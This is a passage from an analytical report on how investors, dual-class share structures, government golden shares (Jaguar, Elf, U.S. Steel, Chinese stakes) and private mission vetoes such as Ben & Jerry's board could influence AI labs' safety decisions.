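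One rough test of Tallinn's influence is whether labs did what he publicly asked. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab announced a pause, and a year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which outscored GPT-4 on many tests. Anthropic's leaders did not follow this request, his best-known, though they may have taken his concerns seriously in other ways.

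### FTX and Dustin Moskovitz

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, most of a $580 million round. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a major funder of AI safety work, but Anthropic gave him non-voting shares and no board seat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said in an interview that Bankman-Fried had seemed enthusiastic about AI and concerned about safety, but that there were enough warning signs to keep him out of the company's governance.

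This caution served Anthropic well. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. If his shares had carried votes or a board seat, a bankruptcy administrator might have had a say in Anthropic's decisions. Founders may therefore have good reason to refuse votes to a safety-minded investor, because they can't be sure that the investor is trustworthy or will keep the shares.

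FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in Anthropic because they had to raise money for creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company and the proceeds at $884 million, but that sum covers only the first of two sales in 2024. The two sales together raised about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer in the first was a company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. The sales moved the stake from a safety-minded owner to investors with ordinary financial aims.

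Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety commitment of that period, in September 2023. At the time, the bankrupt exchange FTX still held one of the largest early stakes in the company. The people managing that stake had no reason to press for such a policy, because their job was to repay creditors.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. According to press reports in 2025, his stake was worth about $500 million and he had moved it into a nonprofit. He evidently had some access to the company's leaders. After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether the company had broken an understanding that its releases would not push AI capabilities forward. Moskovitz had said he got that impression from Amodei, and the writer Gwern Branwen recalled a similar conversation from 2022.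 Whatever Amodei told them, neither man had a contract, and an investor who relies on an impression has no remedy if the company acts differently.

Even an owner with voting shares may not be able to vote them. Rijo reports that two charities holding Anthropic shares have given Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote on their behalf.

### A board seat without shares

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

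The grant came with a board seat, which Google had not obtained from Anthropic by 2024 despite investing 85 times as much. As a director, Karnofsky could see board papers, question the executives and vote. OpenAI needed the money more in 2017 than Anthropic needed any one investor in 2024, and it could give a donor a board seat without having to offer seats to other investors.

It is still hard to name a decision about risk that Karnofsky's board seat changed. In February 2019, while he was a director, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released the model in stages over nine months. Open Philanthropy would have wanted this kind of caution, but OpenAI's public explanations did not attribute it to him or the board.

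The seat may have had more effect on who joined the board later. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director that year and was one of the four who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Neither was there as Open Philanthropy's delegate, and directors have to use their own judgement. But a well-connected funder can help to put people who share its concerns into voting positions.

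### Leverage or persuasion

One explanation for this record is that labs respond to people who can withhold computing power or future money, or hire away their staff. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire Altman and his colleagues helped reverse his removal. SoftBank later made part of its funding conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. Safety-minded owners seldom supply computing power or employ hundreds of engineers, and their money has become a tiny part of what labs raise. On this view, they had the most leverage in Anthropic's first years.

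Early investors may also influence founders through years of unrecorded conversation. Founders and funders often knew each other well. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on AI before he founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky was close to both Amodeis. An argument over dinner in 2018 might have shaped a safety policy that Anthropic wrote in 2023, and a regulator reading commercial contracts would find no evidence of it.

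Investors' influence is hard to measure because safety-minded investors look for founders who already agree with them. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was writing about the dangers of advanced AI before the company existed. Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI. If a lab with safety-minded investors behaves cautiously, the investors may have persuaded the founders, or may have chosen founders who were already cautious. An adviser like Amodei may also have shaped his funders' opinions about AI as much as they shaped his.

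Dated private messages would help to separate these explanations. A lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has already made many of the founders' early emails public. If similar records from Anthropic showed a founder changing a release plan after hearing an investor's objection, they would be strong evidence of persuasion. If the founder changed it only after the investor threatened to withhold money, leverage would be the better explanation.

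Disagreements would also be informative, such as when a lab's computing supplier wants a quick release and an early safety-minded investor wants a delay. If labs repeatedly sided with the supplier, that would suggest that investors have little influence through conversation when their requests conflict with a lab's needs. A single case would be weaker evidence, because the lab might have had good technical reasons for its choice.

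The two explanations also differ on what should happen as a lab grows rich. Influence that depends on money should fade once the lab can easily replace the investor, while influence on the founders' beliefs could last as long as they run the company, even if the investor has sold every share. Anthropic's recent history fits both, because the company has kept publishing safety policies while raising enormous sums from commercial investors, and its founders cared about safety from the start.

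A better test would be to look at labs whose founders had shown no interest in catastrophic risks before a safety-minded investor arrived. If several of these labs later adopted stricter rules than similar labs without such investors, there would be much stronger evidence that investors can influence labs through persuasion. Safety-minded investors would then also have a reason to back new labs whose founders are still forming their views, even though buying Anthropic's listed shares would be far simpler.

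## What happens when votes are separated from money in dual-class companies?

A safety-minded owner who buys voting shares in a technology company may gain little influence from them, because founders often keep shares with ten votes each. The founders can then win every general vote while owning a small part of the company.

### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Suppose insiders own a fraction x of a company's shares and have k votes per share, while everyone else has one vote per share. The insiders have kx votes and the others have 1 − x, so the insiders' part of the total is:

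**kx / (kx + 1 − x)**

If insiders own a fraction x of the shares, with k votes per share, and all other shares carry one vote, the insiders have a majority when kx > 1 − x, or x > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, they need just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%.

Companies can separate votes from money further by also issuing shares with no votes. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the ten-vote Class B shares make up 6.9% of the stock and carry 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The formula still works, but only for the shares that can vote, and Class B is about an eighth of those. Another 45% of Alphabet's stock has no votes. Alphabet pays its employees in this non-voting stock, so it can issue hundreds of millions of new shares without reducing the founders' voting power.

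Founders with ten-vote shares can still lose control by giving away stock. If they own 10% of a company and every other share carries one vote, they have 53% of the vote. If they give away four-fifths of their stock, and those shares drop to one vote each when they change hands, the founders are left with 17%. They would need about 50 votes per share to keep a majority. A share with a set percentage of the vote avoids this problem because neither gifts of other stock nor new issues can dilute it. Lichtenberg reports that the Anthropic founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a share of this kind, so an outsider who bought every other share could not outvote them.

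Snap, which makes Snapchat, went further in 2017 by selling the public only non-voting shares. Its two founders kept almost 90% of the vote. Snap's public shareholders can't put a proposal on the ballot, because US rules reserve that right for holders of voting stock.

According to Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, US non-voting common stock dates to 1898 and was so unpopular by 1926 that the New York Stock Exchange refused to list it. Since 1994 the American exchanges have let companies list with unequal votes but have barred them from later reducing existing shareholders' votes. A safety-minded owner who buys voting shares in a listed company therefore knows from the start how unequal the votes are.

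### Do founders' extra votes harm the company?

Most research on dual-class companies is about whether the structure makes shares worth less. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) lists American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when they had more of the votes.

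That pattern doesn't prove that the votes caused the harm, since founders of weak companies may choose different share structures. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting each company's structure from facts about it when it listed, such as whether it was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira are sceptical, because a company named after its founder probably differs from others in ways that also affect its value. With this correction, the harm from extra votes was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the benefit to investors of insiders owning equity generally held up, which makes it the better-supported finding.

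The effect also seems to change as companies age. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones that had listed within two years of them. At the end of the listing year, Tobin's q (roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets) averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others. The premium lasted about six years and then turned into a discount. Only dual-class companies run by founders under 49 had a premium at listing, so investors may have been paying for the founder more than for the share structure.

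Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. They also found that share prices rose by 4.4% when companies that had been listed for at least 12 years announced that they would give every share equal votes. Share prices did not change significantly when younger companies did the same.

Kim and Michaely found that innovation slowed more at ageing dual-class companies than at single-class ones. A newer study, *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), instead found a lasting increase in innovation when it compared changes at companies that adopted a dual-class structure with changes at companies that didn't. Valuations rose at first and then declined. Founders who are safe from impatient investors may therefore take on more long-term research. At an AI lab, that could mean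 better safety work or faster progress towards dangerous models. None of these studies measured harm to the public.

Extra votes don't seem to keep chief executives in their jobs either. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman of 79 dual-class companies that had raised venture capital. In a typical year, 7.0% of them replaced their chief executive without a sale of the company, compared with 7.6% of similar single-class companies. But buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class companies. If the share structure caused that difference, a founder's votes could help protect a safety-minded lab from a buyer that is careless about safety.

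### What investors pay for a vote

Investors have kept buying these shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed in the United States in 2025, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. Dual-class companies made up about 10% of all those that listed between 1980 and 2025.

Technology companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2024 beat the market by an average of 13.8 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed it by 15.4 points. When Ritter compared each company with others of similar size and valuation, the dual-class companies were 18.6 points ahead and the single-class ones 2.4 behind. There were only 309 dual-class companies, so a few huge successes could have raised their average substantially. Founders of the most promising companies can also demand the most votes,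 so the companies' promise could explain both the votes and the returns.

At companies where both classes of share trade, the difference in price shows what investors will pay for extra votes. Kim and Michaely found that this voting premium was 3.8 percentage points higher at older dual-class companies than at younger ones. They suggest that control becomes more valuable as insiders find more ways to benefit at other shareholders' expense. Another explanation, from Adams and Ferreira, is that insiders' stakes at older companies have shrunk and votes have become easier to contest. But *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) shows that the premium can badly misstate what votes are worth. In its model, an extra vote is worth nothing to a large investor who already decides the outcome.

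That explanation matters for a small owner. Suppose founders with ten-vote shares own 8% of a company, which gives them 46.5% of the vote. A safety-minded fund that owns 7% in ordinary shares has only 4.1% of the vote, but together they have a majority. The founders might then make concessions on safety to keep the fund's support. If they owned 10%, they would have a majority on their own and could ignore the fund.

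### AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet

Founders control the vote at Meta and Alphabet, both of which develop advanced AI models. Shareholders with small stakes can still submit proposals for a vote at the annual meeting. These are usually requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. Several proposals in 2026 concerned AI, and all of them failed.

Neither company publishes results by share class, so outside support can only be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B vote went against the shareholder proposals and removes those votes from the count. The table applies the same method to the results in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If some Class B holders voted in favour, outside support was lower than shown.

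| Proposal | Support in the full vote | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI training data | 12% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9% | 29% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee oversee AI | 4% | 11% |
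| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31% | 96% |

The AI proposals would have lost even without the founders' votes, though those votes made defeat certain. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted equal votes, but most did not want to use them to supervise AI. Their interest in supervising AI also seems to be falling. According to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Amazon has only one class of share, so unequal votes can't explain its results.

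Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Some of these proposals may simply have been badly designed. The AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet were also modest. They asked for reports, assessments or a change to a committee's duties, and none asked either company to delay or restrict a model. A proposal that did might never reach a vote, because US rules let companies leave out proposals about their ordinary business. In 2026, when the market regulator had stopped reviewing requests to exclude proposals, Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

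Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal on AI oversight. The proposal must have come after the committee was created, because its text, which appears in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, complains about changes that Alphabet made to the committee's charter that same month. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* therefore seems wrong to treat the committee as a case of a proposal moving the company before the vote.

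A lawsuit is a much better explanation for the new committee. Shareholders sued Alphabet's leaders in December 2021 over alleged monopolistic practices, and Alphabet's *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) told the court in July 2025 that the settlement would require the committee. The settlement also commits $500 million to compliance reforms over ten years, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025). The court kept the power to enforce the settlement, as Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports.

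Shareholders without control changed how Alphabet's board works, but they did it through a lawsuit that took almost four years. The suit relied on accusations of lawbreaking, and a shareholder who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no comparable claim. It is also unclear whether the new committee helps with AI risk. SHARE (2026), the Canadian investor group that filed the oversight proposal, points out that Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from its audit committee's duties in the same month.

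### Should founders' extra votes expire?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known argument for time limits on extra votes in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but markets change and the founder ages. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money from their mistakes. They still have a strong reason to keep control, because they receive all of its private benefits. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the outside shareholders vote to extend them.

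Few founders give up their extra votes unprompted. Of the 373 dual-class companies in Kim and Michaely's data that listed between 1994 and 2015, only 56 had switched to equal votes. About two-thirds of dual-class companies had a clause that could end the extra votes, but most of these clauses took effect when insiders sold or transferred their shares, which insiders can avoid. Only 6.4% had a time limit. The review site Yelp, for example, listed in 2012 with a limit of seven years.

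The evidence on ageing companies supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's case for a time limit on founders' extra votes if the aim is a higher share price, but a safety-minded owner has a different aim. When a founder's extra votes expire, power passes to the other shareholders, and most outside votes at Meta and Alphabet went against even mild AI proposals. A time limit would help if the founder was reckless, but could hurt if the founder was the main person resisting pressure for faster releases. Nobody can know at listing which kind of founder the company will have in ten years.

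Another law professor, Dorothy Lund, defends non-voting shares in *Nonvoting Shares and Efficient Corporate Governance* (2019). Many small investors and index funds have little reason to study the companies they own, so their votes add noise or follow someone else's advice. Lund argues that these investors could buy non-voting shares at a lower price, leaving the votes to people who do the research. A lab could use this idea to give technically informed owners more influence. But it works only if informed outsiders can buy the voting shares, and at Snap the founders kept most of the votes.

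### The founder as opponent or ally

A safety-minded owner who disagrees with a controlling founder cannot win a vote, but can use one to find out how many other investors agree. Winning over other outside shareholders would be worthwhile even if the proposal lost, because directors and employees might take a request more seriously if 80% of outside shareholders supported it. Most AI proposals currently get less than 40% of the outside vote.

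An owner who agrees with the founder is in a better position, but only while they agree. The founder can appoint careful directors, refuse a takeover and accept lower profits, and the other shareholders cannot block these choices by voting. But if the founder decides that a competitor's progress justifies a risky release, the owner is a minority shareholder who cannot outvote the founder. Founders also die or sell, and at many companies their shares then drop to one vote each.

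The best time to ask for a more durable right is therefore while the founder still agrees. A founder with a majority of the votes could support a charter amendment that gives a class of shares held only by the ally a veto over certain releases or the right to elect a director. The founder would then need the ally's class vote to take that right away. If the founder praises caution but refuses to be bound by it, the ally at least learns how far to rely on the founder's agreement.

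## How do state golden shares work, and have their vetoes held?

Since the early 1980s, governments have used golden shares to hold vetoes over companies they no longer own or never owned. The results have often depended more on whether the government wanted to use the share than on its wording. In 2025 the White House kept a U.S. Steel plant running by threatening to use its single golden share, but it also had many other ways to pressure the company.

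### Britain's special shares

Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state-owned companies in the 1980s but didn't want foreign buyers to take over the most sensitive ones. In many of them it kept one "special share", typically with a face value of £1. Shareholders in a British company can normally change its articles (its internal rules) with three-quarters of the votes cast. At a company with a special share, they also needed the government's consent to change certain articles.

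Those articles usually barred any one investor from holding more than 15% of the shares. Some also barred the company from selling its main business or winding itself up. Defence companies also had limits on foreign ownership and foreign directors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gives the arms maker BAE Systems as a current example of a company with a golden share. BAE's chief executive and most of its directors must be British.

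Ministers did not always use these powers. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1987, the Treasury could have used its share to control Britoil's board, but it let the takeover go ahead after BP made promises about its operations in Scotland. The carmaker Jaguar had a 15% cap that was due to last until the end of 1990. In October 1989, while Jaguar's managers were negotiating to sell a minority stake to General Motors, the government announced it would give up the cap early. Ford soon bought the whole company for £1.6 billion. But in 1996 the government blocked a planned bid by the American utility Southern Company for the electricity generator National Power by refusing to give up its share.

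Jaguar's managers relied on a veto they did not control. A safety-minded owner who counts on a government or a founder to block a dangerous sale takes the same risk, because the holder of the veto may choose not to use it.

### Five choices in the design

Whoever drafts a golden share has to specify which decisions it covers, what triggers the right, who exercises it, how long it lasts and what information the holder receives. The table compares the golden share in Jaguar with France's in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and the US government's in U.S. Steel.

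| Choice | Jaguar, 1984 | Elf-Aquitaine, 1993 | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any holding above 15% | Large holdings, and the sale of key subsidiaries | Plant closures, investment cuts, moves abroad and others |
| Trigger | An investor tries to pass the cap | An investor passes a threshold, or Elf plans a sale | The company plans a listed step |
| Who exercises it | A minister | The economy minister | President Trump or his designee, later two departments |
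| How long it lasts | Until the end of 1990 | No end date | No end date for the share, but several vetoes expire |
| Information | Takeover bids are public | Two government representatives on the board, without votes | One director on the board |

If a golden share requires approval in advance, the company cannot act until the holder approves. If the holder must instead object by a deadline, the company can go ahead once the deadline passes without an objection. Approval in advance is safer when a mistake would be hard to undo, but it also lets a slow or hostile holder paralyse the company.

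Investors accept a golden share more easily if it has an end date, but potential buyers then know how long they have to wait. The British government's golden shares in the regional electricity companies of England and Wales lapsed in March 1995, and within a few years other firms had bought most of those companies.

A government can learn of a takeover bid from the news, but a plant closure or a training run starts as a private plan. A veto over such a plan is of little use unless the company must notify the government before acting.

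### Why Europe's top court rejected the Elf share

France kept its golden share in Elf when it privatised the company in 1994. Anyone who wanted to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of Elf needed the economy minister's approval first. The minister could also stop Elf from selling its controlling stakes in four subsidiaries, including its businesses in Gabon and Congo, or from using those stakes as security for a loan.

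The European Commission sued France in the European Court of Justice, arguing that the share restricted the free movement of capital between EU countries. France replied that it needed the share to protect its oil supply in a crisis. In *Commission v France* (2002), the court agreed that a country's oil supply is a matter of public security, which can justify limits on investment. But the decree that created the share gave the minister no criteria for a decision, so investors could not predict what would lead to a refusal, and a judge would have had little basis for reviewing one. The veto over the subsidiaries had the same fault. France lost the case and abolished the share later that year.

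On the same day, the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two pipeline companies. The companies had to notify a minister before selling their pipelines or changing how they used them. The minister could object only if the plan threatened Belgium's energy policy, and had to do so within a strict time limit and give reasons, which the company could challenge in court. After these judgments, a golden share could survive in the EU if it served a narrow public purpose, set objective criteria and let courts review its holder's decisions.

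Britain lost a similar case in 2003 over its special share in the airport company BAA. It had argued that the share was just a term of private company law, but the court held that the government had used its public powers to create it. A foundation that negotiated a veto as an ordinary investor would therefore probably not face the same challenge. It might still want to adopt the Belgian terms, because the lab's other investors would then know when to expect a veto, and a judge could enforce it more easily.

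### The share in U.S. Steel

The US government got its first golden share in June 2025. The Japanese company Nippon Steel had agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump's June order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept the ban in place unless the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. They signed, and U.S. Steel issued the government a single "Class G" preferred share with no economic rights.

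The law firm Weil notes that the agreement is not public, but U.S. Steel filed its new charter with the market regulator. S&P Global (2025), Newsio (2025) and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* described the steps that need the government's consent. The table lists the main ones.

| Step that needs consent | Protected until |
|---|---|
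| Closing, idling or selling the plant at Granite City, Illinois | June 18, 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other plant | June 18, 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 2030 |
| Reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of investment | The money is due by 2028 |
| Changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh | No reported end date |
| Moving the company's legal home, production or jobs abroad | No reported end date |
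| Merging, or buying competing American businesses | No reported end date |
| Making major changes to where it buys raw materials and steel | No reported end date |

The company can idle a plant temporarily in some circumstances. If it takes a listed step without consent, the charter makes that step void from the start. A court can easily declare a merger void, but a similar clause would do less to stop an AI lab from releasing a model, because a court cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

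Besides the veto, the share lets the government appoint and remove one director. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven other directors as of July 2025, so the government's director could learn about a plan and argue against it but couldn't outvote the rest.

The charter is unusual in naming individuals. Spotlight PA (2025) quotes a clause that requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House insisted that the power belongs to whoever is president, although the clause names only Trump. The charter also bars a few named people from acting as his designee, including the head of Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management.

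### The dispute over Granite City

The first test came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, according to Fortune (2025). It planned to keep paying them, perhaps hoping that a plant with a paid workforce would not count as closed or idle.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the company's chief executive, David Burritt, that Trump would use the golden share. U.S. Steel reversed its decision on September 19 and agreed to keep sending steel slabs to the plant for processing. In a statement quoted by The Japan Times (2025), the company said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility" and did not mention the veto. The White House, however, said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics.

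Lutnick's threat kept the plant running without a formal veto, so nobody had to rule on whether U.S. Steel's plan broke the charter. The government had not yet appointed its director and seems to have stepped in only after the company had told its workers. It still had about two months to act before the plant was due to stop. A government that heard about a new AI model when the public did would have no such lead time.

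The threat may only have delayed a closure, because the plant's protection ends in June 2027. Granite City's outlook has improved since the threat, and Burritt (2026) told Congress that U.S. Steel was restarting a blast furnace there. A right to block a closure cannot force a company to restart a furnace. U.S. Steel attributed the restart to customer demand, and 50% tariffs on imported steel probably helped too.

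### Later uses of the share

Two months after the dispute, Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to exercise the vetoes on his behalf. He also appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, as the government's director. By default, both men hold these roles only while they work for the government. The companies had described the directorship as independent, but Shapiro is independent only of U.S. Steel, because he works for the government, which holds the share.

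In 2026 the golden share influenced U.S. Steel's pay talks with the United Steelworkers union, although nobody invoked it. Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) said the union started with some protection against plant closures and moves abroad that it would normally have had to negotiate for. But the veto does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which the union had feared most. Some of the experts thought the company might also offer less on pay and healthcare because it had less freedom to cut costs elsewhere. By late November the union was recommending a contract to its members, which the World Socialist Web Site opposed in *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026). By December 2026 no formal veto had been widely reported.

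*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, published in the Harvard Law Review, defends the arrangement, arguing that a veto is more flexible than a fixed rule because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular step. It also predicts that most legal challenges will fail, because courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security, and the government defines the threat that its conditions must address. The article cites one sceptic, Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, who considers the government's means of enforcement relatively weak.

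The same flexibility would probably have failed the European court's test, because the charter doesn't appear to give the president any criteria for refusing consent. Granite City shows the drawback, since the discussion the article values took place in private and the public never learned what would have justified a closure.

### China's 1% shares

In China, what officials call a special management share combines a small stake with a board seat for the government. A state-backed fund buys about 1% of an internet company's main Chinese subsidiary, which often holds the licences the business needs. The parent company's ownership doesn't change.

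In April 2020, a fund linked to China's internet regulator paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network. Weibo has told its American investors that the fund can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. A year later, a similar fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. That fund also received one of three board seats and gave it to an official who had worked for the regulator. In 2023, the Financial Times reported another such stake in a subsidiary of the technology company Alibaba.

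The effect of these shares is poorly documented. There is no well-known case of a government director using the veto to remove a post or change an algorithm, though such a decision would probably stay private. ByteDance has said that the state's stake exists to meet Chinese licensing rules and does not affect TikTok outside China.

The regulator could already tell these companies what to do without owning shares in them. In 2018, three years before the state bought its stake in ByteDance, Chinese authorities made the company shut down a popular joke app. The regulator also kept punishing Weibo after the state took a stake in it. In December 2021 it fined Weibo 3 million yuan for content violations, having already penalised the company 44 times that year. The shares may still help officials hear about plans earlier and settle disagreements quietly.

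### Have governments sought shares in AI labs?

ByteDance and Alibaba both develop leading AI models, so their special management shares are the closest known examples of a government golden share in an AI lab. But the state bought them to supervise media businesses, and no public evidence connects them to a decision about an AI model. China also has a more direct power, because since 2023 companies have had to register most public chatbots with the authorities before launch, whoever owns their shares.

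In the United States, the discussion has been about money. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to a fund that would share the returns from AI with the public (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reportedly suggested that all the leading AI companies give up 5% (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

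None of these proposals is known to include a veto or a board seat. A stake of this kind might bring the government little say, as its 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel suggests. The government bought about 10% of Intel without taking a board seat, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A 5% stake in a lab could even make the government less cautious, because delaying a profitable release would cost it money.

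The government would also find it harder to obtain a veto like the one at U.S. Steel from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nippon Steel accepted that veto because the government could otherwise have blocked its $14 billion takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and don't need similar permission to operate. The government might gain leverage if a foreign investor wanted a large stake in a lab or access to its technology, since national security officials can review some of those deals.

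### How much depends on being a state

The government could have obtained similar promises from U.S. Steel without a share. According to S&P Global, a 2023 report to Congress on reviews of foreign takeovers listed many of the same terms, such as keeping operations in the United States and accepting a director approved by the government. The share gave Lutnick a specific right to cite when he contacted Burritt, but Burritt also had to consider that the government sets steel tariffs and decides how strictly to enforce the agreement.

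A private holder of the same share would have little power beyond the veto. If the company ignored the veto, the holder could sue, as the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has sued its parent company. But a company might be more willing to risk a lawsuit from a foundation than from a president. Private holders therefore have a greater need for precise wording, early notice and a way to get a quick court order.

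If safety-minded owners let a government hold a veto over an AI lab, the government could use it for very different ends from theirs. Most of the vetoes at U.S. Steel keep the company producing and investing. Similar terms at an AI lab could stop it from cutting its spending on computing power or shutting down a data centre. If the lab's leaders decided that a pause was necessary, they might need the government's permission.

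## Have private vetoes protected a company's mission?

A private veto holder has to rely on contracts and courts. The best-documented case is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors bargained quietly with the company's owner for two decades, then spent five years in open conflict and lost most of their power.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company the next year for $326 million. To make its bid stand out, Unilever accepted a board it could not control. It appointed two of the eleven directors, and the other nine were independent and chose their own colleagues and successors.

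Fried and Reiter call such directors mission guardians. Mission guardians can put a company's purpose above its investors' returns, and the investors don't appoint them. The 2000 agreement split the company's decisions between the guardians and Unilever.

| Subject | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission and brand integrity | Have primary responsibility | Must not stop the board from doing its job |
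| New products, product standards, marketing and trademark licences | Can block the chief executive | Acts through the chief executive |
| Choice of chief executive | Must be consulted | Appoints |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Have no say | Decides |
| Independent directors' seats | Fill them, and must request any removal by majority | Cannot remove anyone alone |
| Charitable giving | Choose the recipients | Pays, for at least ten years |

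The arrangement had no end date. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the directors, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The agreement was less clear about what the social mission covered. It listed eleven priorities, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. The mission could evolve, but only in ways consistent with its history, and the company's articles described it as both progressive and "nonpartisan". If the directors and Unilever disagreed about a new cause, they had to negotiate or sue.

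The directors and Unilever bargained for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the company's plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever gave way. They also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. Most of this comes from the directors' own court filings, and they had reason to make the board look effective. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

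### The Israeli licence

In 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

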